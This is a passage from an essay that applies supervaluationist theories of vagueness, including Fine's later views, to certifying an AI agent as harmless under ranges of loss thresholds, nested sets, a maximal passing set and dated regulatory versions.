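One of Fine's reasons concerns the law of excluded middle, under which each loss is either harmful or not. In his 1975 theory, he tried to combine this law with individual borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he now thinks the two are incompatible and gives up the borderline cases. He still holds that nobody can deny the law for any one loss, but he denies the long conjunction that applies it to every loss in the series, because that conjunction would imply a sharp cut-off.

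Another reason is an impossibility theorem about "determinately". An adequate description of a sorites series should fit the obvious verdicts at the two ends and rule out every way of dividing the series sharply. Fine proves that, under very general conditions, no description that uses "determinately" can do both. Bolton argues that the theorem needs even fewer assumptions than Fine suggests, but doesn't find it completely convincing, because it relies on reductio.

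*Global Indeterminacy* (2008), a report of one of Fine's talks, mentions that his new logic gives up the familiar inference from *A* and "not both *A* and not-*B*" to *B*. This blocks the sorites. We can accept that a loss of 200 euros is harmful, and that it is not the case that 200 is harmful while 199.99 isn't, without having to conclude that 199.99 is harmful.

Suppose a specification forbids any loss that is harmful and not promptly refunded. If the agent obeys it and causes a harmful loss, an engineer would expect to conclude that the refund was prompt. In Fine's later logic this doesn't follow, because "promptly" is vague too. Williamson objects that this logic rejects too many innocent inferences of this kind. A verifier that checks one precisification at a time can keep them all, because nothing is vague within a precisification. On Fine's later view, however, it uses the wrong model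 of vagueness.

### What the proof still establishes

These objections challenge supervaluationism as an account of what vagueness is and of what makes vague sentences true. In *On Supervaluations, Meaning and Consequence*, Jones distinguishes giving such an account from the more modest aim of using the theory as a formal tool for reasoning with vague words. Bolton argues that no theory of the meaning of vague words could be strictly correct, but that some may still be good theories. An engineer can likewise treat supervaluationism as a good theory without holding that it is strictly correct.

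If a company stipulates that *P* contains the thresholds from 50 to 200 euros, a proof that no run is harmful under any of them is an ordinary mathematical theorem. Higher-order vagueness can't make it false. The doubt enters when someone uses the theorem to say that the agent is harmless:

1. No run is harmful under any definition in *P*.
2. Every admissible definition is in *P*.
3. Therefore, no run is harmful under any admissible definition.

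The verifier proves line 1, but line 2 is a judgement about a vague word.

Line 2 requires only that *P* include every admissible definition, so *P* can also include some that are clearly too strict. If everyone agrees that a loss of 20 euros is harmless, the range can start at 20.01 euros, and nobody has to find the point at which thresholds become admissible. An agent that never loses more than 15 euros can therefore be called harmless despite the uncertainty about 49 and 50. However, an agent with a worst loss of 35 euros no longer gets a certificate, although it may well deserve one.

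A generous set also makes refutations safer, since they carry over to any smaller set inside it. But it makes indeterminate verdicts less safe, because the agent may fail only under definitions that don't belong in the set. To show that an agent really is indeterminate, an engineer should use a small set containing only clearly admissible definitions.

### A verdict for each of several sets

A certificate could therefore report verdicts for several sets, each inside the next. The table shows four agents with different worst losses.

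| Thresholds in the set | 15 euros | 49.50 euros | 120 euros | 250 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 180 euros | verified | verified | indeterminate | refuted |
| 50 to 200 euros | verified | verified | indeterminate | refuted |
| 40 to 240 euros | verified | indeterminate | indeterminate | refuted |
| 20.01 to 300 euros | verified | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate |

A buyer can see that the certificate for the agent with a 49.50-euro loss depends on the exact range, but not the one for the agent with a 15-euro loss. The buyer learns much more from this than from the word "verified" alone.

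Each set still has a sharp boundary. An agent that loses 39.99 euros passes the third set, but one that loses 40 doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Mark Sainsbury's complaint about logics with infinitely many truth values: "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". It also suggests the reply that a polygon models a circle better as it gains sides, even though every side is straight. The reply suits engineering, where an approximation can be good enough. But someone has to choose how many sets to use, and a seller will probably advertise the row with the most favorable result.

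### The largest set that passes

Another option is to report every definition under which the agent passes:

P_max = { p : ∀r ∈ R, ¬H(p, r) }

The agent is verified for a set *P* exactly when *P* lies inside P_max. For the agent with a worst loss of 49.50 euros, P_max contains every threshold above 49.50. A certificate can give this figure without anyone first choosing between 49 and 50, and readers can compare the figure with their own view of harm.

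This leaves the hard judgement to the reader, who may know less about harm than a regulator does. It also can't replace a standard chosen in advance, because even a very harmful agent passes some definitions. An agent that can lose 5,000 euros counts as harmless at every threshold above 5,000. If developers could use P_max as the admissible set, every agent that passes at least one definition would be verified.

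The largest set is also harder to describe when definitions differ in more than one number. It may have gaps. Under the rule against harming only one of two account holders, for example, an agent can pass at low and high thresholds but fail in between. The set can include only definitions that someone has written, so if nobody has written one that covers disclosing the user's illness to her relatives, nothing in P_max shows that it is missing.

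### Dated versions of the set

A regulator could instead publish a dated set, certify agents against it and revise it when people's judgements change. The essay on Keefe proposes a similar theory of vagueness, loosely based on work by Hao-Cheng Fu. People classify cases, their classifications imply a set of precisifications, and the set changes when they make a judgement that conflicts with it. In its example, someone considers five objects in order and at first treats the second as a clear case. He then compares it with the borderline object next to it and decides it is borderline too. Later he compares it with the clear case on its other side and changes his mind again.

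Most revisions would require only a partial recheck. After removing definitions, the regulator has to recheck only the indeterminate systems, provided some definitions remain. After adding definitions, it has to check only the verified and refuted systems, and only against the new definitions. If version 2 of the set lowers the starting point from 50 to 49 euros, the regulator has to check a verified agent at only 100 more thresholds.

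Under this scheme, the agent with a worst loss of 49.50 euros would be verified in version 1 and indeterminate in version 2. If version 3 restored the old range, the agent would be verified again, even though nobody had changed its software. Each version also has a sharp boundary while it is in force. The essay answers this worry by saying that anyone who examines the boundary will see no difference between the cases on either side and revise the set. That may describe how people use words, but a regulator can't issue a new version every time someone looks closely at the old one.

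Dating the set also doesn't settle what a revision means for past certificates. Suppose a user lost 49.50 euros while version 1 was in force. If the meaning of "harmful" has changed since then, the certificate may have been correct when she relied on it. If the meaning stayed the same and the regulator had left out an admissible threshold, the certificate never justified calling the agent harmless. The date doesn't show whether the meaning changed or the regulator made a mistake.

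Small revisions can also produce their own sorites. Lowering the starting point by one cent will rarely seem worth opposing, but 3,000 such revisions would lower it from 50 euros to 20, and the set would then include a definition that counts a clearly harmless loss as harmful. Regulators should therefore compare each new version with the clear cases as well as with the previous version.
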